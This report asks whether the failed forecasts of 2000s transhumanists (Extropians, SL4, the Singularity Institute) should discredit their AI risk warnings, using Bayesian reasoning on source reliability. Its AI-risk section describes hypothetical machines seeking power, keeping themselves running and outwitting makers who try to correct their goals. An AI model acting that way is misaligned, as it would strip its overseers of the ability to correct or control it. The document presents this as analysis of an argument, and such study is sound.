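# Guilt by association between AI risk and failed transhumanist forecasts

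## What did AI risk advocates of the 2000s believe, and who were they?

In the 2000s, most of the people who warned that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic came from a small community of transhumanists, who believe that technology can and should take human beings far beyond their present biological limits. Members of this community also discussed machines that would build products atom by atom, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and a coming "singularity", when something smarter than humans would appear and radically change everything else. Some gave dates for their predictions. Sceptics have since cited this association as a reason to doubt the AI warnings. This is guilt by association, which means trusting a claim less because of the other beliefs, or the reputation, of those who hold it. It can be reasonable or mistaken, and judging this case requires knowing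 who these people were, which of them believed what, and what they claimed about AI.

### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

Modern transhumanism grew up around the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More (formerly Max O'Connor), a philosophy student from Bristol, launched in 1988 with a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow. The AI researcher Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, puts the first issue's print run at 50 copies. The magazine's name was coined as the opposite of entropy, and readers who adopted its ideas called themselves Extropians. An email list followed in 1991 and an Extropy Institute in 1992. "Dynamic optimism" was one of the group's official principles, and most members were libertarians who wanted little or no government. McClellan (1995) profiled them in *The Tomorrow People* for the British newspaper *The Observer* and found about 360 paid-up members and another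 500 people following the list. Max More told him that private ownership of the air and the oceans would help reduce pollution.

AI risk advocates of the 2000s were few but wrote a great deal. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive, counts 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over about eight years of the original list, on subjects as varied as Mars and morality. The archive also includes the successor list, for a total of 256,000 messages over 20 years.

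Other organisations were active alongside the list. The engineer Eric Drexler and his then wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement more academic and more open to people who were not libertarians. By the mid-2000s the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

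The branch concerned with AI came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined these discussions as a teenager. In 1999 he started a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, described the Extropians list as more or less its parent, and repeated the complaint that the Extropians spent too little time on what to do now. A second list opened in February 2000. It was called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", his label for the ideas furthest beyond what most people can think about calmly. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as an offshoot of the Extropians list whose big topic was artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with broad abilities like a person's.

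In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It did the most of any organization to spread warnings about AI in these years, but it began with a plan to build an AI itself. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for a machine whose goals are safe for humans.

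The Institute was very small. *Master Document*, an internal planning draft of January 2008, records a bank balance of $568,842 and a yearly budget of about $391,000, a little under half of it for research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sat on the board. The advisers included Bostrom, by then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Peterson of Foresight; the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey; and Peter Cheeseman of NASA's Ames Research Center. Outsiders could not have read the draft at the time, but they could have seen much the same ties at the Institute's yearly conference that October. The announcement, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), lists Foresight and the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* among the partners. The speakers included Kurzweil and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, as well as established figures from industry and academia such as Intel's chief technology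 officer, Justin Rattner, and the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal.

By then the argument had two more outlets. One was Overcoming Bias, a group blog started in 2006 about errors of reasoning, whose leading writers were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The other was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic book that Bostrom co-edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. Cato Unbound's short author profile, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists his two chapters in the book, one on cognitive biases that distort judgments about global risks and one on AI as "a positive and negative factor" in such risks.

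Eight names come up again and again in arguments about this community.

| Person | Place in the transhumanist circle | Connection with the AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Drexler | Proposed molecular nanotechnology; co-founded the Foresight Institute | Among those Hanson invited to a 1998 debate on the singularity |
| Ralph Merkle | Worked on molecular assemblers; argued publicly for cryonics | Wrote in *Extropy* on copying minds into computers |
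| Marvin Minsky | AI pioneer whom Goertzel counts among the movement's well-known names | Spoke at the 2008 Singularity Summit |
| Max More | Co-founded *Extropy* and the Extropy Institute; signed up for cryonics | Expected human-level AI, doubted a sudden explosion |
| Robin Hanson | Leading contributor to *Extropy* | Organised the 1998 debate; doubted a sudden explosion |
| Ray Kurzweil | Best-selling author on accelerating technology | Singularity Institute director; co-founded the Summit |
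| Nick Bostrom | Co-founded the World Transhumanist Association | Adviser to the Institute; wrote on risks of human extinction |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropians list regular; started SL4 | Co-founded the Institute; its main writer on safe AI |

The overlap in people is plain. Overlap in belief is another matter, and a name on a mailing list is thin evidence of it.

### Three ideas that travelled with the AI warning

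Molecular nanotechnology is Drexler's proposal, from his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, to build things atom by atom with machines the size of molecules. The main such machine is the molecular assembler, a programmable device that would put each atom or molecular fragment where the design specifies and could, in principle, copy itself. Supporters argued that this was plausible because living cells already run on molecular machinery that stores energy, builds structures and reproduces. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues expected it to lead to desktop factories that could make nearly anything and robots small enough to enter a cell and repair its DNA. Nanoscale materials science, which was drawing billions of dollars in research money by the mid-2000s, is a separate field. Most of its scientists distanced themselves from Drexler, and the Nobel laureate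 Richard Smalley held that assemblers of his kind were impossible.

Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Robert Ettinger launched the idea in 1962. He reasoned that chemical activity nearly stops in liquid nitrogen, so a body can be stored for as long as medicine needs. Revival would still require repairing both the original cause of death and the damage from freezing. The Extropians looked to nanotechnology for those repairs, which tied their belief in cryonics to their belief in nanotechnology. Merkle popularised a small table of outcomes in which a person lives only if they sign up and cryonics works. This is an argument for signing up even if success is unlikely, and Krieger and colleagues call the chance of revival "small but finite".

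People have used "the singularity" to mean several things, often in the same conversation. Vinge, who popularized the word, summarized his version in two claims in an email exchange that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) conducted on the Extropians list. He said that technical progress would plausibly produce superhuman intelligence before long, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any past advance. Others used the word for accelerating change in general, or for a date beyond which nobody can predict anything. Bostrom complained in 1998 that people were conflating distinct claims about speed, superintelligence and unpredictability. Here it means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the upheaval that people expected to follow.

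### The AI risk claim, taken apart

AI risk advocates of the 2000s believed that machines far more capable than humans could cause a catastrophe unless people deliberately made the machines' goals safe. By 2008, their case could be divided into five propositions. Many people accepted some of these and rejected others.

1. **Machines can far exceed human ability.** The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. The proposition is that such a machine is possible and that people may well build one.

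2. **The change could be fast.** Designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that beats people at all such work would therefore design a better machine, which would design a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's variant was a "seed AI", a program of moderate intelligence that could rewrite its own code. The proposition needs only a serious chance of speed.

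3. **High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.** Bostrom's illustration in 1998 was a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He saw nothing incoherent in it, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a thing. Yudkowsky's answer was that people might do so without meaning to. He argued that simple rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, would have deadly consequences that their authors never intended.

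4. **Many goals lead to seeking power.** Almost any aim is easier to reach for a machine that keeps running and commands more resources, so a machine could come into conflict with people without any malice towards them. Stephen Omohundro, another adviser to the Institute, made the general argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. The thought had turned up earlier in fiction. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such ideas, finds it in Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a computer worm comes to protect itself and gather resources.

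5. **Work on safety should start early.** If a machine can outwit its makers, they may have no chance to correct its goals afterwards. Good saw the difficulty. His best-known sentence says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, and Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quotes it with the proviso that often drops off the end: provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the problem.

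None of the five contains a date. Their advocates often had dates in mind, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, but the arguments don't depend on those dates. The worry also predates the Extropians. *AI Risk & Opportunity* traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would displace humans as the dominant agents on the planet.

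### Who disagreed with whom

The best record of opinion inside the circle is Hanson's (1998) *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, for which he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. They included Drexler, Minsky, More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Good, as well as non-Extropians such as the economist Hal Varian. Thirteen replied, and two weeks of open argument on the Extropians mailing list followed. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished eight of the comments as a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

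Several of the best-known participants disputed the claim about speed. Hanson argued that people make the easy improvements first, so becoming smarter gets progressively harder. He noted that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet the pace of improvement in computer chips had not picked up. In the exchange with Finney and colleagues, he added that economic growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, so the link between thinking speed and progress could not be simple.

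More had "no doubt" that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that a sudden leap would follow, because a superintelligence would still have to run experiments, wait for the results, raise money and work with slower people and firms. He thought great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and he forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity". The physicist Michael Nielsen called it highly questionable that AI would come to dominate every area of life that matters to humans. Even Vinge, who thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome, ranked no singularity at all as the second most likely, because programmers would fail to master the complexity of their own software.

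Views on the danger of AI varied just as widely. In 1998 Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have unintended values, but only if somebody made a serious mistake. By 2002 he was ranking superintelligence high in a catalogue of threats to human survival. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace people and did not mind. Goertzel, who thought Moravec was partly playing devil's advocate, quotes him telling an interviewer in 1993 that what people do hardly matters, since they will be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel himself was the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2008, but he did not accept its argument that AI needs to be Friendly by design.

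If transhumanists shared a doctrine, it was that technology would turn out wonderfully and should arrive sooner, not that AI was dangerous. Krieger and colleagues answer two questions about the singularity at some length, covering computing power and likely timing, but do not mention the possibility of a machine with bad goals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared their friends' high expectations of technology but drew a gloomier conclusion about AI. This is some evidence against the idea that they simply picked up the worry from the group along with their other beliefs, though it doesn't show that their expectations of technology were sound.

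### The observer at the end of 2008

A fair test of the discount has to fix a date, because readers today know much of what happened later. This report uses a "2008 observer", an imagined outsider who is careful, reasonably well informed, and judges only from what was public at the end of that year. This observer could read *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Overcoming Bias and the later years of the Extropians mailing list archive. The list's early years were closed because subscribers had agreed to keep them private.

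In the 2000s, many of the forecasts that now count as failures had not yet come due. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. The most common guess for the singularity that Krieger and colleagues report was about 2035. They thought nanotechnology was just possible within ten years, though whoever wrote that answer leaned towards 20 or 25. When the 2008 Summit was announced, Rattner's date for machines catching up with humans was 2050. Merkle's proposed trial of cryonics, which would freeze a group of patients and count how many can be revived, has a waiting period of 150 years.

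A few predictions, including Good's, had already failed by then. But most of the beliefs the observer encountered looked strange and had not yet been tested, and holding strange beliefs is weaker evidence of poor judgment than a record of being wrong.

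## When is the company a claim keeps evidence against it?

Learning that the people warning about AI also plan to have their bodies frozen may or may not be a reason to doubt the warning. Logic textbooks list several arguments of this kind as fallacies, yet juries, employers and patients judge claims by their sources every day, and often they are right to. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish where a claim came from, who makes it, who else believes it, and how often its supporters have been wrong.

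### Origins, speakers, company and records

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for or against the ring, and later chemists confirmed the structure by other means. Similarly, a novelist wrote about a power-seeking machine in 1977, decades before Omohundro's paper, but this is not evidence for or against the paper's claims.

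An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* objects to such arguments as diversions. In its example, the Democrats claim that a protective tariff would raise the cost of living, and somebody responds by bringing up the party's past failings without addressing the claim. But the same text accepts that a speaker's character is relevant to witness testimony. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who published a book on the ad hominem in 1998, also held that attacks on credibility are sometimes reasonable, especially when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word.

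Guilt by association uses the speaker's other beliefs, and the people who share them, as evidence against a claim. A merely social connection gives this argument no force. It has force only if there is a reason why error in those other beliefs makes error in the claim more likely. For example, the members of the group might all reason in the same careless way, or copy their opinions from one another.

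A track record is how a person's or group's earlier checkable predictions turned out. This too is a fact about people, so a strict ban on personal arguments would wrongly exclude it. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who cannot judge the subject can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these.

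Goldman argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers without having the expertise themselves, because a question can be hard for outsiders at one time and easy at another. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such answers right must have some special way of finding them out, even if the novice never learns what it is. The method works only for predictions whose dates have passed, which is why the 2008 observer had so little evidence to use.

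Bad company is not on Goldman's list, though he does not claim that the list is complete. It can still matter through something that is on the list, most likely bias. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He considers a bias that a whole research community shares harder to deal with, because a novice who asks a second member gets the same bias again. People who hope to escape death have a motive to believe that the necessary technology is coming soon, but their warnings about AI are harder to attribute to wishful thinking.

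### Do people treat association as evidence?

In *Because Hitler did it!*, the psychologists Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) studied the crudest version of the argument, that something is bad because Hitler did it. They treated this "ad Hitlerum" as a special case of the ad hominem and analysed it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

On a Bayesian account, the strength of the argument depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener thinks that Hitler adopted 60% of the bad policies open to him and 20% of the good ones. The ratio is 3, so a listener who was 50% confident that a policy was bad should become 75% confident on hearing that Hitler adopted it. If the listener thinks he adopted the same share of good and bad policies of some kind, as might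 be true of road building, the ratio is 1 and his adopting one is no evidence of whether it is good or bad.

Harris and his colleagues ran three experiments and found that people's ratings of the argument were sensitive to the factors that matter in the Bayesian formula. They used participants' own stated probabilities to calculate how convincing those participants ought to find the argument. This made the test unusually strict, because the researchers had no free parameter to adjust to make the theory fit the data. They describe the result as the first quantitative evidence of this kind for the Bayesian approach to argument. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* reports another experiment, which also found people extremely sensitive to whether a personal attack bears on the truth of what the person said. The paper questions whether jurors could suppress this sensitivity in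 a courtroom.

So people who judge a claim by the company it keeps are not simply committing a fallacy. But the experiments test whether people reason consistently from their own probabilities, and those probabilities can be badly wrong. Someone who overestimates how often transhumanists have failed would discount their AI warnings far too much, even while reasoning consistently.

### What happens when a source loses its credit

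The same method gives a simple model of the AI case. Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments do not address the reliability of the source, whereas a Bayesian approach can take it into account.

Let H be some claim about a speculative technology, and let T be the fact that a community asserts H. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

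odds on H after hearing T = odds on H before × P(T if H is true) / P(T if H is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of the community's testimony. To find it, let r be the probability that the community is reliable on speculative technology. A reliable community asserts a claim with probability *a* if the claim is true and with a lower probability, *b*, if it is false. An unreliable community asserts claims for reasons that have nothing to do with their truth, perhaps because they are exciting, so it asserts true and false ones with the same probability, *c*. An observer who does not know which kind of community this is has to average over both:

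likelihood ratio = [r*a* + (1 − r)*c*] / [r*b* + (1 − r)*c*]

Failed forecasts lower r, the probability that the community is reliable. Suppose a reliable community would get 30% of its difficult forecasts wrong and an unreliable one 60%. Each failure is then twice as probable if the community is unreliable, so it halves the odds that the community is reliable. An observer who starts with r at one half goes down to one third after one failure and one fifth after two. The table shows how this observer's confidence in H changes, with *a* at 0.8, *b* at 0.2, *c* at 0.5 and a prior (the probability before hearing from the community) of 10%. These numbers are only illustrative.

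| What the observer knows of the community | r | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly reliable | 1 | 4 | 31% |
| May or may not be reliable | 0.5 | 1.86 | 17% |
| The same, after one failed forecast | 0.33 | 1.5 | 14% |
| The same, after two failed forecasts | 0.2 | 1.27 | 12% |
| Certainly unreliable | 0 | 1 | 10% |

The last column falls towards 10% but not below it. This does not depend on the numbers chosen. The numerator of the likelihood ratio minus its denominator is r(*a* − *b*), which cannot be negative, so the ratio cannot drop below 1. Discrediting a source therefore removes the support its testimony gave the claim, but does not turn that testimony into evidence against the claim.

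Cook (2011), in *Bad logic, but good statistics*, writes that a statement from an unreliable source isn't necessarily false "though it is more likely to be false". It is more likely to be false than the same statement from a reliable source, but no more likely than if the unreliable source had said nothing. Cook treats the source as a way to form a prior, which a listener then has to update with data.

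Disagreement from someone with low reliability can still be evidence against your view. The philosopher Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, imagines that you are 90% reliable on some subject and he is 60% reliable. You will be right in most of your disagreements, but because he is still better than chance, his dissent should lower your confidence from 90% to about 86% if the two of you make your mistakes independently.

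### Could bad company push a claim below its prior?

A community's endorsement can be evidence against a claim if the community is anti-reliable, meaning that it is more likely to assert a claim if the claim is false. If the figures in the example were reversed, so that the community asserted 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones, the likelihood ratio would be one quarter, and the community's endorsement would lower the probability of H from 10% to under 3%. For an observer who is unsure whether the community is reliable or anti-reliable, with these symmetrical figures, the endorsement counts against the claim only if anti-reliability is more probable.

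According to a summary of Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, faulty reasoning does not produce conclusions that a listener can simply negate to reach the truth. Someone who answers true-or-false questions at random still gets half of them right. To be wrong nearly every time, a person would need some way to track the truth and then avoid it. Yudkowsky later applied this to flying saucers in an article for Cato, which is quoted in *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*. He wrote that embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, but that this is evidence against aliens only if flying-saucer cults are less likely to exist when aliens do.

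Whether a community is wrong "more often than chance" depends on how often forecasts of that kind come true, which is not always half the time. If bold technological forecasts each have a 5% probability of coming true on general grounds, and a tenth of those that a community endorses come true, the community is wrong nine times out of ten, but its endorsement has still doubled a forecast's probability. A long list of misses therefore cannot establish anti-reliability without some idea of how often such forecasts succeed. Likewise, a couple of hits prove little if the community chose forecasts that were likely to come true anyway.

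The prior may be very low, in which case returning to it leaves the claim with little credence. There are countless possible catastrophes that nobody discusses. If the only reason to single one out is that an unreliable group did so, an observer should give it no more credence than the others. According to the summary of Yudkowsky's post, it takes a lot of evidence merely to locate a good hypothesis. But the observer can have other reasons to take the claim seriously. Oaksford and Hahn (2013) note that belief in what people tell us depends partly on how well it coheres with our other beliefs and information. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines owed nothing to the Extropians, so an observer who found it plausible should keep whatever credence it supported, however badly the Extropians' forecasts turned out.

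The absence of leading scientists from a claim's supporters can also be evidence against it, since one might expect them to accept a claim that was true and had strong evidence behind it. Their absence is much stronger evidence if they rejected the claim after studying it than if they had never heard of it. In both cases the evidence comes from the scientists, so an observer who has already allowed for their absence should not count it again because the remaining supporters are embarrassing.

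### How many witnesses is a community?

A related mistake is to count a community's members as if each were a separate source. Goldman shows what is wrong with this by considering a guru and a follower. Write X for the guru's belief in H and Y for the follower's. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is the product of two fractions:

P(X if H) / P(X if not H) × P(Y if X and H) / P(Y if X and not H)

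A blind follower believes whatever the guru does, so the top and bottom of the second fraction both equal 1 and the follower adds no evidence. Goldman points out that the same is true of someone who goes along with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, provided that the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second person had some chance of catching the first person's mistake, for example by investigating separately or by listening to the first person's reasons and looking for objections the first person had missed.

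On this reasoning, several hundred subscribers to a mailing list might count as only a handful of independent sources. Their errors should also be counted this way. If fifty people repeat one man's forecast and it fails, that is closer to one failure than to fifty, and an observer who halves the odds of reliability once for each person has made a serious mistake. The Extropians argued publicly about a sudden intelligence explosion, so they were not blind followers, at least on AI. Any agreement among them is therefore stronger evidence than repetition would be, though weaker than if they had come to the subject separately.

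### When the argument makes its author irrelevant

The model so far treats the community's word as the only new evidence. But the AI risk advocates also published their reasoning, which a reader can examine without trusting them. Yudkowsky, who had an obvious stake in the matter, discussed this in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a man, Arthur, who hears two surprising statements about rocks. Arthur gives the first a probability of 90% because it comes from Barry, a famous geologist, and the second 10% because it comes from Charles, a teenage delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes. Neither has offered any reasons, so Arthur can judge the statements only by who made them. In a second scenario, Arthur can compare arguments. David supports a surprising statement about physics with detailed arguments and references, while Ernie supports an equally surprising one with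 an argument that involves several leaps of faith.

Authority and argument do not work in the same way. A listener who knows that Barry is an expert still has a good deal to gain from hearing his reasons. A listener who has fully understood the reasons has little left to gain from knowing that he is an expert. This is because of how expert opinion comes to be evidence in the first place. The facts about rocks produce the evidence, the evidence leads a competent geologist to an opinion, and the geologist tells Arthur. If Arthur can inspect the evidence directly, the opinion at the end of the chain is only a summary of what he has already seen. Screening off is the technical term, and it has an exact meaning. An argument A screens off its source S from the claim H if

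P(H given A and S) = P(H given A)

When the equation holds, the author's other beliefs make no difference. For example, a valid proof by a cryonicist is as good as one by anyone else.

But it holds only for someone who can check the whole argument, and Goldman explains why a novice usually cannot. The novice often lacks some of the premises, is badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion, and does not know most of the objections a specialist would raise. Not knowing the objections is the most troublesome in practice, because an argument can look complete when its author has left out, or never came across, a fact that refutes it. Careful authors do this less often than careless ones, so a reader who finds no flaw in an argument still has some reason to ask who wrote it.

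Goldman describes a middle ground between full understanding and blind trust. If one expert answers every objection and the other has no answer to the replies, a novice who cannot judge any of the points may still reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, and he warns that a quick and polished debater can give a false impression of knowing more. *No Trespassing!* (2024), a critique of this line of research, agrees that a novice has little hope of settling the issue directly, but is less optimistic than Goldman that novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgment by assessing the experts.

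Screening off therefore worked better for the 2008 observer on some parts of the AI risk claim than on others. A patient reader could follow most of the argument that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, because it relies on examples and definitions rather than experiments. To estimate the speed of an intelligence explosion, an outsider had to rely on other people's judgment, because the speed depends on how hard it is to improve an intelligent machine, which nobody had done. It is fair to consider those people's reputations when weighing their estimates.

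### Does error about one subject carry over to another?

Everything in the model depends on r, which treats "speculative technology" as a single subject, though it may not be one. A chemist's mistake about molecular machines may be only weak evidence about the same chemist's grasp of software, and weaker evidence about a friend's. To allow for this, let w be the probability that the same strengths and weaknesses govern reliability on both nanotechnology and AI, and suppose that otherwise the two are unrelated. In the example, one failed forecast about nanotechnology lowered r from one half to one third. The community's reliability on AI falls by the same amount if w is 1, to about 0.42 if w is one half, and not at all if w is 0.

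The philosopher Adam Elga gives a reason to set w high for some subjects. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), he argues that when an adviser disagrees with you, you should ask how likely each of you was to be right, as you would have judged it before thinking the question through. This often means giving equal weight to an equally good judge. He then considers Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have already argued about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of it. Ann therefore has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Elga adds that if a friend has been wrong often enough on related issues, her disagreement should make you more confident of your own view,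 because you have come to regard her as anti-reliable in the sense used above.

A critic of transhumanism could reason as Ann does, treating cryonics and nanotechnology as allied issues and giving the AI warnings less weight because of them. But Beth was wrong only in Ann's opinion, since nobody has graded her answers. Elga himself shows how little one can learn from such disagreement. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of races and compare their verdicts without learning the results. If one of them assumed in each disagreement that he was 70% likely to be right, he would end up extremely confident that he was the better judge, with no evidence except that they had disagreed, which Elga calls absurd.

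Ann escapes the absurdity because she has reasons for her views on souls and rights, and her low opinion of Beth is only as justified as those reasons. An observer in 2008 who had studied what freezing does to brain tissue might have had a strong case against cryonics, and could fairly have held it against people who ignored the evidence. Merely finding cryonics creepy would not have been a reason to distrust them. Elga's argument also requires the issues to be related in content. He notes that someone may be your equal at arithmetic but not on euthanasia. Beth's errors about souls matter to abortion because the two questions share premises, which is a closer connection than having supporters on the same mailing list.

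*What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (Joshi 2020) discusses the opposite case, in which a pattern of views is suspicious because the subjects are unrelated. It cites a survey of 406 Americans who rated nine political claims, on subjects such as abortion, gun control, the minimum wage and carbon taxes. A person's view on one of these does not commit them to any view on most of the others. Yet answers about the minimum wage and police treatment of African Americans had a correlation of 0.44, about as strong as that between height and weight among male students. A single underlying factor, roughly left against right, accounted for 44% of the variation across all nine questions.

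Joshi thinks this should worry anyone who agrees with one side about everything. If that side is right on every disputed question, the other side is wrong on every one, and ignorance cannot explain that. People who know no physics give scattered answers to a physics test, while physicists' answers cluster around the truth. Two opposed clusters on unrelated questions are therefore more likely to come from loyalty or one-sided information, and members of both should moderate their views. Joshi considers whether one side might be less intelligent, more hostile to experts or sensitive to the wrong moral considerations. He finds the moral explanation the most promising, but has doubts about the questionnaires behind it.

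Brian Hedden replies in *The Rational Partisan* with a model in which clustering is a good sign. In the model, many people think independently, and each is slightly more likely than not to answer any question correctly. The rest copy one of several opinion leaders, who are no more reliable than anyone else. Someone who is right 60% of the time has only about a 0.6% chance of getting all of ten questions right. But the fully correct set of answers is still more common among the independent thinkers than any other set, so they form a cluster around it. Someone at the centre of one of two clusters therefore has about a 50% chance of being right about everything. The other cluster need not be anti-reliable, because its members followed a leader who was better than chance and happened to make some mistakes.

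This helps the partisan less than it may seem. Hedden accepts that, without evidence about which cluster is which, confidence on each question the clusters dispute should fall from 60% to about 50%. He allows direct evidence on a question to break the tie, so the arguments on that question matter again. His model also requires people who are better than chance and do not share a bias. That is plausible for many everyday questions, but it is much less clear that anybody in 2008 was better than chance at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

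Neither model fits the transhumanists exactly. Joshi's argument needs two opposed camps, but most people outside the movement had no settled opinion about molecular assemblers or superintelligence. The transhumanists were one cluster in a largely indifferent population, and either experts or disciples can form such a cluster. Hedden suggests that near misses, people who agree with the cluster on most questions but differ on one or two, might help distinguish the two cases. Many near misses appear when independent thinkers converge on the truth, whereas followers tend to copy the whole set of views. He admits that this difference depends on details of his model. The transhumanists had many near misses, including Hanson and More, who dissented on speed, Moravec, who dissented on whether human extinction would be bad, and Goertzel, who dissented on Friendly AI.

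Joshi's challenge is also weaker if all the opinions rest on a single principle, because holding them together then needs no special explanation. But if that principle is false, it can make many of the opinions wrong. He gives the example of an engineer who plans a moon landing using 2.62 metres per second squared for lunar gravity instead of 1.62, and so gets one calculation after another wrong. For transhumanists, the shared principle might be that engineers will soon build whatever the laws of physics allow. If the AI risk claim depended on that belief, then w is high and every failed forecast about nanotechnology counts against the claim. If it didn't, most of those failures don't count against it.

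## How have critics argued from the company AI risk kept?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argued in 2000 that the transhumanists' beliefs rested on shared premises, and that those premises were false. Few later critics have relied only on the embarrassing association. Most have combined a complaint about the people involved with a claim about machines, morals or money, and many of those claims don't depend on whether molecular assemblers or cryonics work.

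### The premise that faster computers bring intelligence

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to six interlocking beliefs. He said its followers thought that patterns of information were the best way to understand reality, that people were nothing more than such patterns, that subjective experience was unreal or unimportant, and that something like Darwinian evolution explained all creativity. They also expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price, to improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed. The sixth belief was that computers would soon become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. Lanier attributed it to Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler, and thought it seemed to follow from the other five. Fehlinger (2000), in *A harrumph at the Singularity*, told the Extropians' mailing list that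 Lanier's target was "Singularitarian thinking (as it is known around here)".

Putting three men on a list proves nothing about any of them, but Lanier also had an argument about software. To start an intelligence explosion, somebody has to write the first program that can design a better one, and he saw no evidence that people could. He thought believers were counting on fast hardware and simulated evolution to produce that program. But software had not kept up with hardware. In 2000 his laptop had to run overnight to index his files, though a far less powerful one had needed only about an hour ten years earlier.

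His reasons were that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work, that the slowest component holds up the others, and that large programs accumulate old code that causes endless small incompatibilities. He also doubted that a program could transform itself quickly, because in every example he knew, things that can change fast can't change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, for example, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

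Lanier asked readers to judge this argument separately from his objections to the other beliefs, and it deserves that. It counts against the claims that machines can far exceed human ability and that the change could be fast. It gives no reason to think that a powerful machine would have good goals. A reader who agrees that large programs rarely behave as their makers intend might find the warning about goals more plausible. Lanier was less careful about Alan Turing, the mathematician who first argued at length for machine intelligence. He wondered whether Turing had taken up the idea as an escape from sexuality and mortality, which has no bearing on whether Turing was right.

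Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* that many of Lanier's points "aren't really arguments at all" but a collection of anecdotes and engineering frustrations. Lanier had mentioned a prediction that *Time* magazine got wrong in 1966, and Kurzweil objected that this did not discredit all discussion of trends. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism" and compared him to the biochemists of 1985 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and so could not believe that anyone would finish it in fifteen years. But Kurzweil's objection applies to his own example too, because a single remembered failure or success is a poor substitute for counting how often such forecasts come true.

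### Faith, death and the missing experts

Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric, attacked transhumanism on his blog for years. He summed up its aims as "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance", or roughly defeating death, building AI and developing nanotechnology. He called the believers "Robot Cultists". In *Still More on Superlativity*, Carrico (2007) explained that he expected big changes himself, and used "superlative" only for treating technology as an independent force with a sublime significance and looking to it for the deeper meaning that people usually seek in religion. He thought this attitude encouraged groupthink and a disdain for the body.

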